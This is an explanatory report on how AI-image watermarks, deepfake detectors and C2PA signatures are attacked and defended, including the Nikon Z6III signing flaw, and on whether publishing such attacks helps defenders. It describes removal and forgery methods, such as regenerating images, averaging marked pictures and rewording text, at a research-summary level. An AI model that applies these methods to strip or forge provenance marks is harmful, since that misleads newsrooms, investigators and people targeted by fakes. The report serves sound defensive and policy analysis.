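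The weakest attacker knew nothing about the system and tried ordinary edits such as compression, blurring and resizing. The University of Edinburgh's *deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds* gives a success rate of just over 50% for simple attacks, but the most effective edit succeeded 99% of the time against one method and about 1% against another. It succeeded more than half the time against six of the 14 methods.

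The university also describes the strongest attackers as having full knowledge of the image generator. In the paper, they have full knowledge of the fingerprinting system, and none of the attackers can see inside the generator. Keeping the generator's design secret would therefore not have stopped these attacks.

Forging a fingerprint was harder than removing one. Forgers with full access succeeded at least 97% of the time against four methods, but those with only a substitute system succeeded at most about 26% of the time. A forger has to push the picture towards one particular generator, whereas an attacker removing a fingerprint can push it towards any of the 11 wrong ones.

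More accurate methods tended to be easier to attack. The most accurate one identified the right generator for 98% of untouched pictures, but the substitute-system attack succeeded against it in 78% of cases. A method that examines the noise in a picture resisted the same attack 90% of the time but identified the right generator for only 67% of untouched pictures.

The study did not test whether a detector could still tell that an attacked picture was AI-made. Confusing one generator with another would mislead an investigator who wants to know whose system made a picture, but it may not matter to a newsroom that only wants to know whether the picture is real. The generators were also research models that produce small portraits, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial generators.

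*SPRINT* (Yao, 2025) proposes a defence that gives the fingerprinting system a secret, so that an attacker who knows the method still can't calculate the changes needed to fool it. The system identified the correct generator out of 12 candidates 99% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. This would bring such systems closer to meeting Kerckhoffs's principle, but designers' poor record of testing their own defences is a good reason to wait for outsiders to try to break this one.

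### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Image detectors can fail badly on recent images even when nobody is trying to fool them. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested 12 published detectors on 10,000 images from a 2026 benchmark, 6,390 of them fake. Their AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.62. Five detectors did better than chance, two did no better, and the other five did worse, tending to rate real images as more likely to be fake than the fake ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

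Faulty installation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers first reproduced most of the published results for three of the detectors on the original test pictures. The likelier cause is that detectors learn the traces left by older generators and are then used on pictures from newer ones.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test that showed the same gap on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. Openly available detectors lost about half their AUROC, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. These results support the judgement in the EU's code of practice that forensic detectors are still immature, although the best text detectors are now much more mature than that judgement suggests.

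Commercial image detectors do better, but they often disagree. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five of them on 45 images, and at least one tool disagreed with the others on 35. Libero's *Questi software hanno sempre più difficoltà a scovare i deepfake nel web* reports that Hive and Sightengine correctly identified all 15 authentic photographs, while ScamAI classified up to 40% of them as fake. Fifteen photographs are too few to show that Hive or Sightengine is safe to rely on.

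Much of the disagreement came from photographs that AI had lightly retouched without changing their meaning. Hive and Sightengine classified 27% of these pictures as AI-generated, and ScamAI classified 93%. AI did change the pictures, so neither figure is simply an error rate. An "AI-generated" label on such a picture, like a watermark on an edited photograph, doesn't mean that the scene was invented.

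Hive had a perfect score on the photographs, but Libero reports that the detector classified a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café as AI-generated. The video appeared after Netanyahu had been out of public view for several days, and the false result fed a conspiracy theory that he was dead.

The New York Times ran more than 1,000 checks on over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The Times journalists concluded that the tools can help confirm a suspicion but should not be relied on alone, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI zalewa sieć coraz lepszymi fałszywkami. Detektory nie nadążają*. An invented harbour scene was among the harder images to identify, perhaps because some companies train their detectors mainly on faces, to prevent fraud. The tools did better with fake audio, according to The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really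 work?* (2026), though only seven could check it.

### When the signature holds but the system fails

A valid C2PA signature can't reveal what happened before the signing, and it is no help once the record has gone.

Signed metadata is easily lost. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in January 2026 with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Of two common ways to save the video, one kept the signed record and the other lost it. ChatGPT also wrongly said that a video with an intact record had none, so a person who asked the chatbot instead of using a C2PA reader would have missed the record.

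A camera can also sign a photograph of a staged event or of a screen showing an AI-made picture. The signature correctly shows that the camera took the photograph, even though the scene is false.

The Nikon Z6III, a professional-level camera, had a more serious problem. Nikon added C2PA signing to it in 2025 to protect people from falsified and manipulated images. About a week later, Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, found that the camera would sign an image made with its multiple-exposure function, which combines several shots into one, even if one of them was an unsigned picture from another camera. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the forgery as genuine, according to Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service*.

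PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then obtained a valid signature on an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The attack required a camera with signing switched on, but no stolen key or weakness in the signature itself, because the camera signed image data without checking where it came from.

Nikon suspended the signing service on 5 September 2025, the day after the first press report. The suspension stopped more owners from installing certificates, the digital credentials that let a camera sign images, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. Nikon later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

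Revocation works only if the checking software looks up whether a certificate is still valid. *Photo news* from heise online reports that Horshack found that other checking sites still accepted the forged images. Revoking every certificate also affects honest photographers, because a checker can't tell their pictures from the forgeries by the signature alone.

The camera commentary site Z System User, in *Content Inauthentication*, blames Nikon's lack of reliable outside testers. It can't prove that such testers would have caught the flaw, but one owner found it within about a week of the launch using a function described in the camera's manual, so a modest trial beforehand would have had a good chance of finding it.

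## Have published attacks led to stronger tools?

Researchers who publish attacks often say their work helps designers build better tools, and for image watermarks this is partly true. Some later papers cite a published attack as the reason for their designs, which resist that attack in tests, though other attacks can still defeat them. Some important improvements had nothing to do with attacks. Published attacks have also given defenders samples they can use to learn what a removal tool does to a picture.

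### From the finished picture to the starting noise

Most early image watermarks were small changes to a finished picture. Tree-Ring, which dates from May 2023, moved the mark into the noise a picture starts from. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) wanted an invisible mark that would survive ordinary edits, and were not responding to a removal attack. They drew on text watermarks such as the green list, which influence a model's random choices instead of altering its finished output.

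Tree-Ring watermarks pictures made by diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. It writes a pattern of rings into the frequency spectrum of the starting noise. Its detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise, then looks for the rings. Rotating a picture also rotates its spectrum, but a ring looks the same after a rotation. The threat model covered common edits such as cropping and blurring, but not redrawing the picture with another image model.

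A month later, *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described an attack on watermarks added to finished pictures. Such watermarks make only small changes to a picture, so the attack adds enough noise to hide them, then uses a generative model to reconstruct the picture. The attacker needs a marked picture and a public model, but no key, detector or knowledge of the watermark. The attack removed more than 99% of the marks made by three of the four watermarking methods tested. It worked against the fourth, StegaStamp, only when the noise was heavy.

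The paper also proves a limit on every possible detector. Let r be the size of the watermark's change, measured in the representation to which the attacker adds noise, divided by the amount of noise. After the attack, a detector with false-positive rate f must miss at least this share of the marked pictures:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − r)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If r is 1 and the false-positive rate is 1%, the formula gives Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 0.91, so no detector can find more than about 9% of the marks. If r is 3, the limit rises to about 75%. A larger change is harder to remove, but it also damages the picture more. StegaStamp, which withstood attacks longest, visibly blurs pictures.

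The limit is much weaker for Tree-Ring, because changing the starting noise makes the generator produce a noticeably different picture. The attack by Zhao and colleagues drew attention to this existing defence. They found that Tree-Ring resisted the attack, and urged researchers and companies to move towards marks of this kind.

Later tests support that advice. When Cao and colleagues ran the diffusion version of the 2023 attack, the detectors still read more than 96% of the message bits from Gaussian Shading and PRC, two watermarks placed in the starting noise. They read only 62% from RivaGAN, which marks the finished picture. Yet Google's widely used SynthID also marks the finished picture, and the 2023 attack was among those that seemed to defeat it in the small MarkNull test.

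### Designs that answered an attack

The clearest case of an attack leading to a new design is the ZoDiac watermark. Zhang, Bearfield and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-Resilient Image Watermarking Using Stable Diffusion*, give the 2023 attack as their reason for building it. In their tests, the attack cut the detection rates of six existing watermarks from 79–100% to 0–48%. Unlike Tree-Ring, which can mark a picture only while a model is generating it, ZoDiac can mark an existing picture. It searches for starting noise that contains the rings and still produces nearly the same picture.

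ZoDiac's detector found more than 98% of the marks after the 2023 attack. However, its false-positive rate was as high as 6.4% in some tests, and at that rate it would wrongly flag 640 photographs in an archive of 10,000 real ones. ZoDiac also did worse against an attack its designers had not considered. In one test, Bulychev and colleagues hid more than half of its marks by adding a second watermark.

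Xuandong Zhao, who led the 2023 attack study, also co-wrote *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024), which introduced the PRC watermark. Its main aim was a watermark that nobody could detect without the key. Such a watermark can't measurably lower picture quality, so companies would have less reason to refuse it. PRC uses a secret code to choose whether each number in the starting noise is positive or negative, and leaves the numbers' sizes random.

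Known attacks still influenced the design. The researchers point out that an attacker can train a substitute detector for Tree-Ring because its pattern is easy to learn. They trained a classifier on 15,000 pictures, half of them with the PRC watermark, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. The same classifier learned to recognise every other watermark they tried.

Independent researchers have since tested PRC. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026), the 2023 attack removed PRC's watermark from only 2 of 186 pictures, while UnMarker removed it from all 186. CtrlRegen+, a newer attack that redraws the picture, removed it from 334 of 500. But Cao and colleagues could still read about 91% of PRC's bits after UnMarker, so it remains unclear how strong that attack is. Their own attack, MarkNull, made PRC's message unreadable.

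Cao and colleagues designed WaveMark (published in October 2026) partly in response to the MarkNull attack. It stores each of its 64 message bits in 31 places in the starting noise, and the detector decides each bit by majority vote. In their tests, the detector read about 88% of the bits correctly after the attack, above the 72% needed for detection. The highest figure among the six rival watermarks was 61%.

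Much of WaveMark's accuracy comes from the vote among its 31 copies. If the copies failed independently, each would have to be right only about 60% of the time for the vote to be right 88% of the time. An attack that lowered each copy's accuracy from 60% to 55% would bring the average picture down to the detection threshold. None of the 14 attacks in the study was designed specifically against WaveMark, so its margin against an adaptive attack is unknown. One existing attack, which treats the picture as a video frame and predicts the next one, leaves only 54% of the bits correct, though it changes the picture a lot.

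Other researchers also need to check WaveMark's lead over its rivals. After blurring, PRC kept all its bits in the MarkNull paper but only 82% in the WaveMark paper, although both tests used 100 pictures from the same kind of generator. Different settings could explain the gap, but if so, the ranking of the watermarks may depend on those settings.

### The same exchange over forgery

The Tree-Ring watermark puts the same pattern into many pictures. *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024) showed that an attacker can reveal much of the pattern by averaging marked pictures, then use it to remove or forge marks. Later designers took this attack into account. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024), which proposes a two-stage watermark, discusses averaging as a weakness of earlier methods. According to *SemBind* (2026), averaging now fails against most watermarks embedded in the starting noise because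 their signal varies from picture to picture.

*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that needs only one marked picture. The attacker adjusts a real image until an unrelated image model represents it in nearly the same way as the marked one. *SemBind* defends against this attack by tying the mark to the picture's content, so that a mark copied onto a different scene should no longer match it.

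The attack also led to new theory. According to *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026), earlier work had shown that such forgeries could succeed but revealed little about when they would. The paper identifies a minimum distortion that a forger without inside access can't avoid.

### Detecting the removal instead of the mark

A removal attack may leave traces of its own. Cao and colleagues published a detector for such traces together with MarkNull. The detector runs a picture backwards to its starting noise and generates it again. An attacked picture tends to change more in this process than an untouched one, which should come back almost unchanged. For one watermark, SleeperMark, the detector caught more than 90% of attacked pictures with few false alarms. It was less reliable against the fast version of MarkNull, whose results overlapped with those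 for untouched pictures. The test did not include pictures with ordinary edits, which a newsroom's detector would have to tell apart from attacked ones.

Goonatilake and Ateniese argue that an attacker must both remove the watermark and leave a picture that passes for an ordinary one. In May 2026, they tested this on six published attacks by training a separate detector on the output of each. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the attacked pictures.

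They then ran five of the attacks on 150 watermarked pictures each. Only one of the 750 results had lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and gone undetected. UnMarker removed the watermark from all 150 pictures and kept them close to the originals, but the detector flagged every one.

These detectors were trained on samples of the same attack they were looking for, so the results don't show how well they would recognise an unfamiliar one. Compression also makes attacks harder to detect. For UnMarker, fairly strong JPEG compression cut the detection rate to about 75% at a 1% false-positive rate, and to about 28% at 0.1%.

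Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The researchers altered the output of one attack so that the existing detector missed 99.97% of the pictures, but a detector trained on the altered pictures separated them perfectly from clean ones. Defenders may therefore be able to catch up after each change if they can get samples of the new output.

Attackers may eventually be able to remove a mark without leaving traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that traces are not inevitable in an idealised model, where the attacker can replace the details that carry the mark with new ones that have the same statistics as ordinary pictures. Nobody has shown how to do this with a real image generator. When the researchers searched for pictures that would pass all their tests, none of the 30 results did.

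A trace shows that somebody processed a picture, but not that AI made it. Someone could run a genuine photograph through a removal tool to make it look suspicious. The processing may also be innocent, since many people crop and resize pictures for ordinary reasons, and this can erase PRC-style marks. *RemTraceNet* (2026), another detector of removal traces, has not been tested against every kind of harmless edit. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend using such scores only to decide which pictures need a closer look.

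This defence depends on what attackers publish. The researchers could run five of the attacks because the code was public, and for the sixth they used pictures its designers had released.

### Adding signed metadata

Companies increasingly use watermarks together with signed metadata. When OpenAI added SynthID watermarks alongside its C2PA metadata, it cited ordinary ways that metadata gets lost, such as screenshots, so its explanation is weak evidence that published attacks caused the change.

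How much it helps to combine a watermark with a signed record depends on how people use them. Suppose the watermark survives in 90% of AI-made pictures and the signed record in 50%, independently of each other. A checker who accepts either signal will recognise 95% of the pictures, but one who insists on both will recognise only 45%. Accepting either signal helps when one is lost by accident, but it does little against someone who wants to remove both, because a screenshot removes the record and leaves only the watermark to defeat.

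Requiring both a watermark and a signature makes forgery harder, because someone who copies a company's watermark onto a real photograph still can't produce the company's signature without its signing key or a flaw in its signing system. However, the checker then misses more than half of the AI-made pictures.

### The theorem in "Watermarks in the Sand"

Better designs can't provide complete protection if the attacker is strong enough. "Watermarks in the Sand", a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and others, proved this under certain assumptions for any watermark in text, images or other content.

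The attacker must be able to judge whether a changed version is still good, and to make small random changes that often keep it good. The proof also assumes that enough of these changes can lead from the marked version to almost any other good version in a feasible amount of time. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

After enough changes, the result depends very little on the marked version the attacker started with, and is close to a random choice from all the good versions. A useful detector must rarely flag good unmarked content, so it will rarely flag this result either. If the remaining dependence on the starting version can change the chance of a flag by at most d, that chance is at most the false-positive rate plus d.

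In the green-list example, the marked text had 130 green words out of 200, for a z-score of 4.2. Suppose each step replaces one word, chosen at random, with an equally good word that is as likely to be green as red. After 200 steps, about 37% of the original words remain, the expected green count is 111 and z is about 1.6. After 600 steps, only 5% remain and z is about 0.2, so the watermark is practically gone.

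The theorem doesn't show that removing a mark takes little computation. Goonatilake and Ateniese ran an image version of the attack that redraws small patches of a picture 50 times in a row. It removed the PRC mark from all 150 pictures in their test, but only 64 stayed close enough to the original to meet the researchers' limit. The theorem requires the attacker to preserve only the content's quality, so the content itself can change. That may be enough for a student who needs any good essay on a topic, but not for someone who wants a particular fake photograph.

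The theorem also doesn't rule out watermarks that stop weaker attackers, such as people who only crop a picture or change a few words. A designer can still make removal slower or leave the attacker with a worse result. The proof covers only signals in the content itself, not signed metadata or a company's own records of what its model produced.

### What the record on adversarial examples suggests

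Research on defences against adversarial examples is a discouraging precedent for watermark research. Researchers have published attacks on these defences for more than a decade. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) expected the answer to be an obvious yes, but could not say so after helping to break another batch of defences. Most designers now tried to break their own work, but their defences still failed in much the same way as earlier ones. Some designers argued at length that their defences avoided a well-known flaw, but the defences turned out to have it.

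Carlini blamed incentives as well as difficulty. A designer who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish, because journals and conferences rarely accept negative results. Reviewers also preferred defences that claimed to work against every kind of attacker, which made modest, accurate claims harder to publish. Publishing attacks corrects false claims, but it doesn't change either incentive.

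Carlini's talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) was gloomier about defences. It contrasted the dramatic progress in image generation since 2014 with the lack of visible progress in robustness. But it also named two gains. Researchers had learned to evaluate defences properly if they tried hard, and they could now prove some robustness for classifiers of realistic photographs. Those proofs drew on diffusion models, which other researchers had developed to generate images.

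Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the outlook has become worse. Researchers could define an attack on an image classifier precisely, as a small change that causes a wrong label. But an attacker can type anything into a language model, and researchers often have to decide whether its answer is "harmful". Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

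The six case studies don't include watermarks, which have some advantages. A removal attack has a fairly clear goal, and testers can measure the detector's error rates. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a watermark detector also has a secret key, and its designer controls the signal it looks for. But the argument about evaluation still applies. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether rewritten text is still good, and a company can change its watermark or detector without telling anyone.

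### Why open attack worked better for ciphers

Cryptography offers a more encouraging precedent. In 1997, the US standards agency NIST invited designers to submit ciphers for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It published 15 candidates, cryptographers attacked them in the open, and NIST chose a winner in 2000. Open attack also eliminated SIKE, a candidate in NIST's contest for encryption that resists quantum computers. SIKE had reached the fourth round, but NIST had not made it a standard when researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core.

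In the 2022 talk, Carlini contrasted research on adversarial examples with the development of AES. He said cryptographers had taken less than six years to arrive at a "basically perfect" cipher, while researchers on adversarial examples were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

The closest parallel in watermarking is the work on PRC, whose designers made a precise claim that others could attack. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes two ways to detect the mark without the key and one way to remove it. It also proposes a new way to generate keys that makes weak ones much rarer. Goonatilake and Ateniese estimate that detecting the mark takes about 2²² operations, or roughly four million, which is very little work for a modern computer. PRC's designers had warned that their settings were too weak for uses where secrecy was critical.

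But the success of cipher competitions may not carry over to watermarks in general. An attacker usually has to learn something secret to break a cipher, but only has to destroy a signal to remove a watermark. Cipher designers can use a longer key, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. Watermark designers can't keep strengthening the signal, because a stronger signal eventually damages the content. And if the assumptions of "Watermarks in the Sand" hold, no competition could produce a watermark that survives every attack.

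A competition could still show which watermarks take the most effort to remove and which are hardest to forge. "Erasing the Invisible" did only part of this, because the organisers chose the watermarks and the contestants only attacked them. In a competition like the one for AES, designers would submit their own watermarks, see the attacks, and defend or withdraw their entries before a company or government chose one. The EU's marking requirement has already taken effect, so companies can't wait for such a competition before choosing their first watermarks.

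### Would the tools have improved anyway?

The published record shows which attacks designers cite, but not what they would have built if those attacks hadn't been published. Tree-Ring came before the 2023 attack, and PRC's designers mainly wanted a mark that nobody could detect. The teams that built PRC and WaveMark included people who had led earlier attack studies and would have known about those attacks even without publishing them.

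Other researchers would probably have found the 2023 attack before long. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one version of it was similar to an earlier method for removing adversarial noise from images, and they cite a separate 2023 paper on using diffusion models to attack watermarks. Defensive ideas can also arise independently. Goonatilake and Ateniese report that Evennou and Kijak reached the same conclusion about removal traces at about the same time.

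The ZoDiac watermark is the best evidence that publication itself made a difference. Its designers had no part in the 2023 attack, but they named it as their reason for building ZoDiac and tested the watermark against it. They also had not made any of the four watermarks in the 2023 study, so a private warning to the makers of those tools would not have reached them.

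## Does publishing an attack help attackers more than defenders?

Because Zhao and colleagues published their 2023 removal attack, ZoDiac's designers could build a defence against it, but anyone who wanted to remove watermarks could read the same paper. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on how much the researchers release and whether defenders can use it. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where flaws are easier to repair than in watermarks.

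### Would attackers find the flaw anyway?

The main argument against publishing an attack is that it lets people use a method they could not have developed themselves. Few people could have devised UnMarker, the attack that disturbs a picture's spectrum. But its developers released the code, and United Nations University notes that people can run it through a simple command-line interface.

Studies of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed, only partly support researchers' common reply that attackers would find the flaw anyway. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes the RAND Corporation's analysis of a collection of more than 200 of them. The flaws stayed hidden for 6.9 years on average, and other people found and disclosed only about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a flaw has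 about a one in six chance of becoming public within three years. RAND could not count attackers who may have found the same flaws and kept quiet.

Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, describe a search for secret attacks of this kind. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then used download records from 11 million Windows computers to find when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, attackers must have already known about the flaw.

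The search turned up 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to secret attacks. Attackers had exploited the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and in one case for 30 months. Some attackers do find flaws first, but the study can't show how often, because it included only flaws that attackers had found.

It also shows how much secrecy limited attacks. Before disclosure, attacks on 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Bilge and Dumitras based this on the number of different malicious files. Some of those files may have been repackaged copies, but the researchers doubt that copies explain the whole increase. Among the flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, 42% came under attack within 30 days.

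The study had no comparison group of flaws that stayed secret, and some attacks might have spread anyway. Still, such a large increase suggests that a few attackers already knew about these flaws and many more learned of them from the disclosure. Publishing an attack on a watermark could likewise let many ordinary forgers do what only a few skilled ones could do before.

### Do makers repair flaws faster under pressure?

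Anyone can copy published attack code in seconds, while the tool's maker may need months to design and test a repair. Supporters of publication usually reply that many makers would fix the flaw slowly or not at all if it stayed private.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this with data from CERT/CC, which passes reports of flaws to software makers, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Companies responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The researchers suggest that its good contacts and its analysis of each flaw may have helped, so publicity is not the only way to speed up a repair.

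A blog's reanalysis of related data from 2001 to 2003 is unreliable, though it seems to agree. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a second model. But in this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a faster patch. Read that way, the first model's printed results imply that companies patched privately reported flaws of average severity faster in 2001 and 2002, and slower only in 2003. Either the post misinterprets its model or the private and public labels in the data are swapped.

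Investors also put pressure on software companies. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a company's share price fell by about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its product.

Publishing an attack can increase the total damage even if it leads to a faster patch. Suppose a patch takes 59 days if the flaw stays private and 30 days if researchers publish it at once. If the few attackers who already know the flaw do £1,000 of damage a day, secrecy costs £59,000. If publication raises the damage to £10,000 a day, it costs £300,000. In this example, publication reduces the total only if it less than doubles the daily damage. But if the maker would never have repaired a secret flaw, secrecy costs more than publication after 300 days.

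Makers of provenance tools also respond to publicity, as Nikon did when it suspended its signing service the day after the first press report. But Nikon had a service it could suspend, and public pressure can't speed up a fix when no fix is possible.

### What about the people who are deceived?

A researcher who publishes an attack gets credit for it, and the tool's maker may get a private warning. The people who might later be deceived, or whose faces and voices might appear in fakes, usually have no say in whether it is published.

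Keeping the flaw secret also leaves schools and newsrooms relying on a tool that doesn't work, without the chance to decide for themselves whether to use it. They need a warning before they buy a detector or write rules around it. Like the picture editor in the earlier example, they need to know how often the detector fails, but they don't need the attack code.

A warning is also more useful to some people than to others. A newsroom can go back to checking pictures by hand, but someone who receives a convincing fake recording of a relative may have no practical way to check it. Researchers could consult groups that represent likely victims before deciding what to release.

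News of a broken tool can also help people dismiss true evidence, a benefit that legal scholars call the liar's dividend. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, law professor Edwards (2026) expects lawyers to use the existence of removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks as proof of any kind, and to argue that a missing watermark does or doesn't matter, depending on what suits their client.

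Some of that doubt would be reasonable, since a missing watermark was never good evidence that a picture is real. The doubt becomes harmful when it spreads to evidence that the attack doesn't affect. For example, news of an attack that removes watermarks might lead people to distrust a watermark that a detector has found. Researchers and journalists can limit the harm by saying whether an attack removes watermarks or forges them. But "watermarks have been broken" is easier to remember than that distinction, and liars can exploit the confusion.

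### Why software may be a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers borrowed the case for openness from software security without checking that it fitted AI. They wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model far weaker than those anyone can now download. OpenAI released it in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay used software security's standard arguments for openness, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

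Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often helps defenders. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was for building owners to replace their locks and give up the convenience of a master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in computer security, the researcher's own field.

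AI misuse can be even harder to defend against, because it often exploits how people deal with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software patch can't change.

The balance therefore depends on whether defenders can use the knowledge as well as attackers can. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They support this with examples and reasoning but no measurements. They consider only the effects on misuse, not benefits such as scientific progress and public oversight of AI companies.

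Watermarks fall somewhere between software and the telephone fraud. A watermark's maker can change it, as with software. But it protects people only if they interpret the detector's result correctly, and the way people interpret results is as hard to change as any other habit.

### What attackers gain from research on watermarks

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have gained the knowledge without the publication. For many removal attacks, they probably would have. Anyone who knows that a text watermark is in the choice of words can guess that rewording the text will weaken it, and pasting an essay into another chatbot to reword it takes no expertise. It is much harder to find a weakness in the secret code behind the PRC watermark, or to work out a green list from thousands of marked texts.

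Attackers also share what they find. One capable person can build a tool for thousands of others, so the average attacker's skill is a poor predictor of how far a method will spread.

Researchers sometimes defend publishing an attack by saying that another team would soon have published it anyway. That may well have been true of the 2023 attack, which resembled earlier work. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding whether to publish and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, because otherwise every team could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

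An attacker must also be able to understand and apply the research. Students who want to disguise an essay are unlikely to read conference papers, so an attack reaches them only after someone has turned it into a program. Even when a program is available, UnMarker's long running time would put off many casual users, though the fast version of MarkNull removes that obstacle.

Publishing an attack most helps people who could use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". To take an invented example, suppose 10,000 people want to remove a watermark. Of these, 50 could invent an attack, 500 could build one from a detailed paper, 5,000 could run published code, and all of them could use a website. The paper then adds 450 capable attackers, the code another 4,500 and the website the last 5,000. The 50 may include a hostile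 government that doesn't need the help, and they might do the most damage, but that isn't a reason to ignore the other 9,950 people who could become able to attack.

Defensive research can help attackers too. Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, was released with a detector for its output. When the detector was used to filter the articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Someone with access to a watermark detector can similarly filter rewritten texts and keep the ones it misses.

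### What defenders gain

Publishing an attack helps defenders only if they didn't already know about it. Google has its own red team and may have found many of the published attacks on SynthID before outsiders did. A school or newsroom has no such team, so it learns more from a paper describing an attack than Google does.

Defenders also need people who can work on a solution. Image watermarking has an active research community, and watermark designers responded to the 2023 attack within about a year. The companies that run the largest watermarking systems have more resources, but outsiders can rarely see whether they use those resources.

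The answer depends mostly on whether designers have a good way to fix the weakness. One forgery attack averaged many pictures carrying the Tree-Ring mark, and designers could counter it by varying the pattern from picture to picture. Attacks that redraw a picture or reword a text exploit a more basic weakness, which designers can't remove completely if the assumptions of "Watermarks in the Sand" hold.

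Defenders may be able to recognise attacked content even when nobody can repair the watermark. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained one detector on the output of six removal attacks, and it caught 97.62% of the attacked pictures in a mixed test set. Such detectors need samples of each attack, so publishing an attack can help defenders.

Finally, a fix has to reach the people who need it. Google can deliver some fixes to everyone at once by updating its detector, but people who run an open image model on their own computers can refuse a new watermark. An update also can't teach every reader that an unmarked picture may still be AI-made.

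These factors favour different choices for different attacks. If an attack is easy to rediscover and the tool can't be fully fixed against it, as with rewording, secrecy protects little and people need the warning. If an attack is hard to rediscover but the tool is easy to fix, as with some forgery attacks, the maker should have a chance to fix it before the details are published. The hardest case is an attack that few people would find and nobody can fix. Publishing the details then enables many new attackers, while defenders mainly learn not to rely on the tool.

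### The removal tools of August 2026

In early August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text. Within days, developers were offering tools to remove the watermark. Guillaume Meyer, who runs an e-commerce AI company, published the first version of the best-known tool after about five hours' work.

Demand was large. On GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star projects they find interesting, Meyer's project had more than 4,500 stars by 13 August, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026). *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had passed 14,000 by 19 August and that American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen by 60% in a week. By the end of September the project had 22,200 stars, according to News Anyway's *AI Watermark Remover Goes Viral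 After Anthropic Rollout* (2026). The Indian Express reports that more than 100 people had contributed improvements. The star counts don't show how many people used the tool.

Some people who wanted a remover did not intend to deceive anyone. Meyer supports labelling content but objects that the watermark does not distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it only edited. Some writers feared that their reputations would suffer if a detector flagged work that was mostly their own.

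Most of the early tools stripped metadata or hidden characters. Removing metadata deletes the signed record from a file. But Anthropic says its text watermark uses no hidden characters, so deleting them leaves the watermark intact. Someone who relied on such a tool could wrongly believe the watermark was gone, just as an editor with a broken detector could wrongly trust its results.

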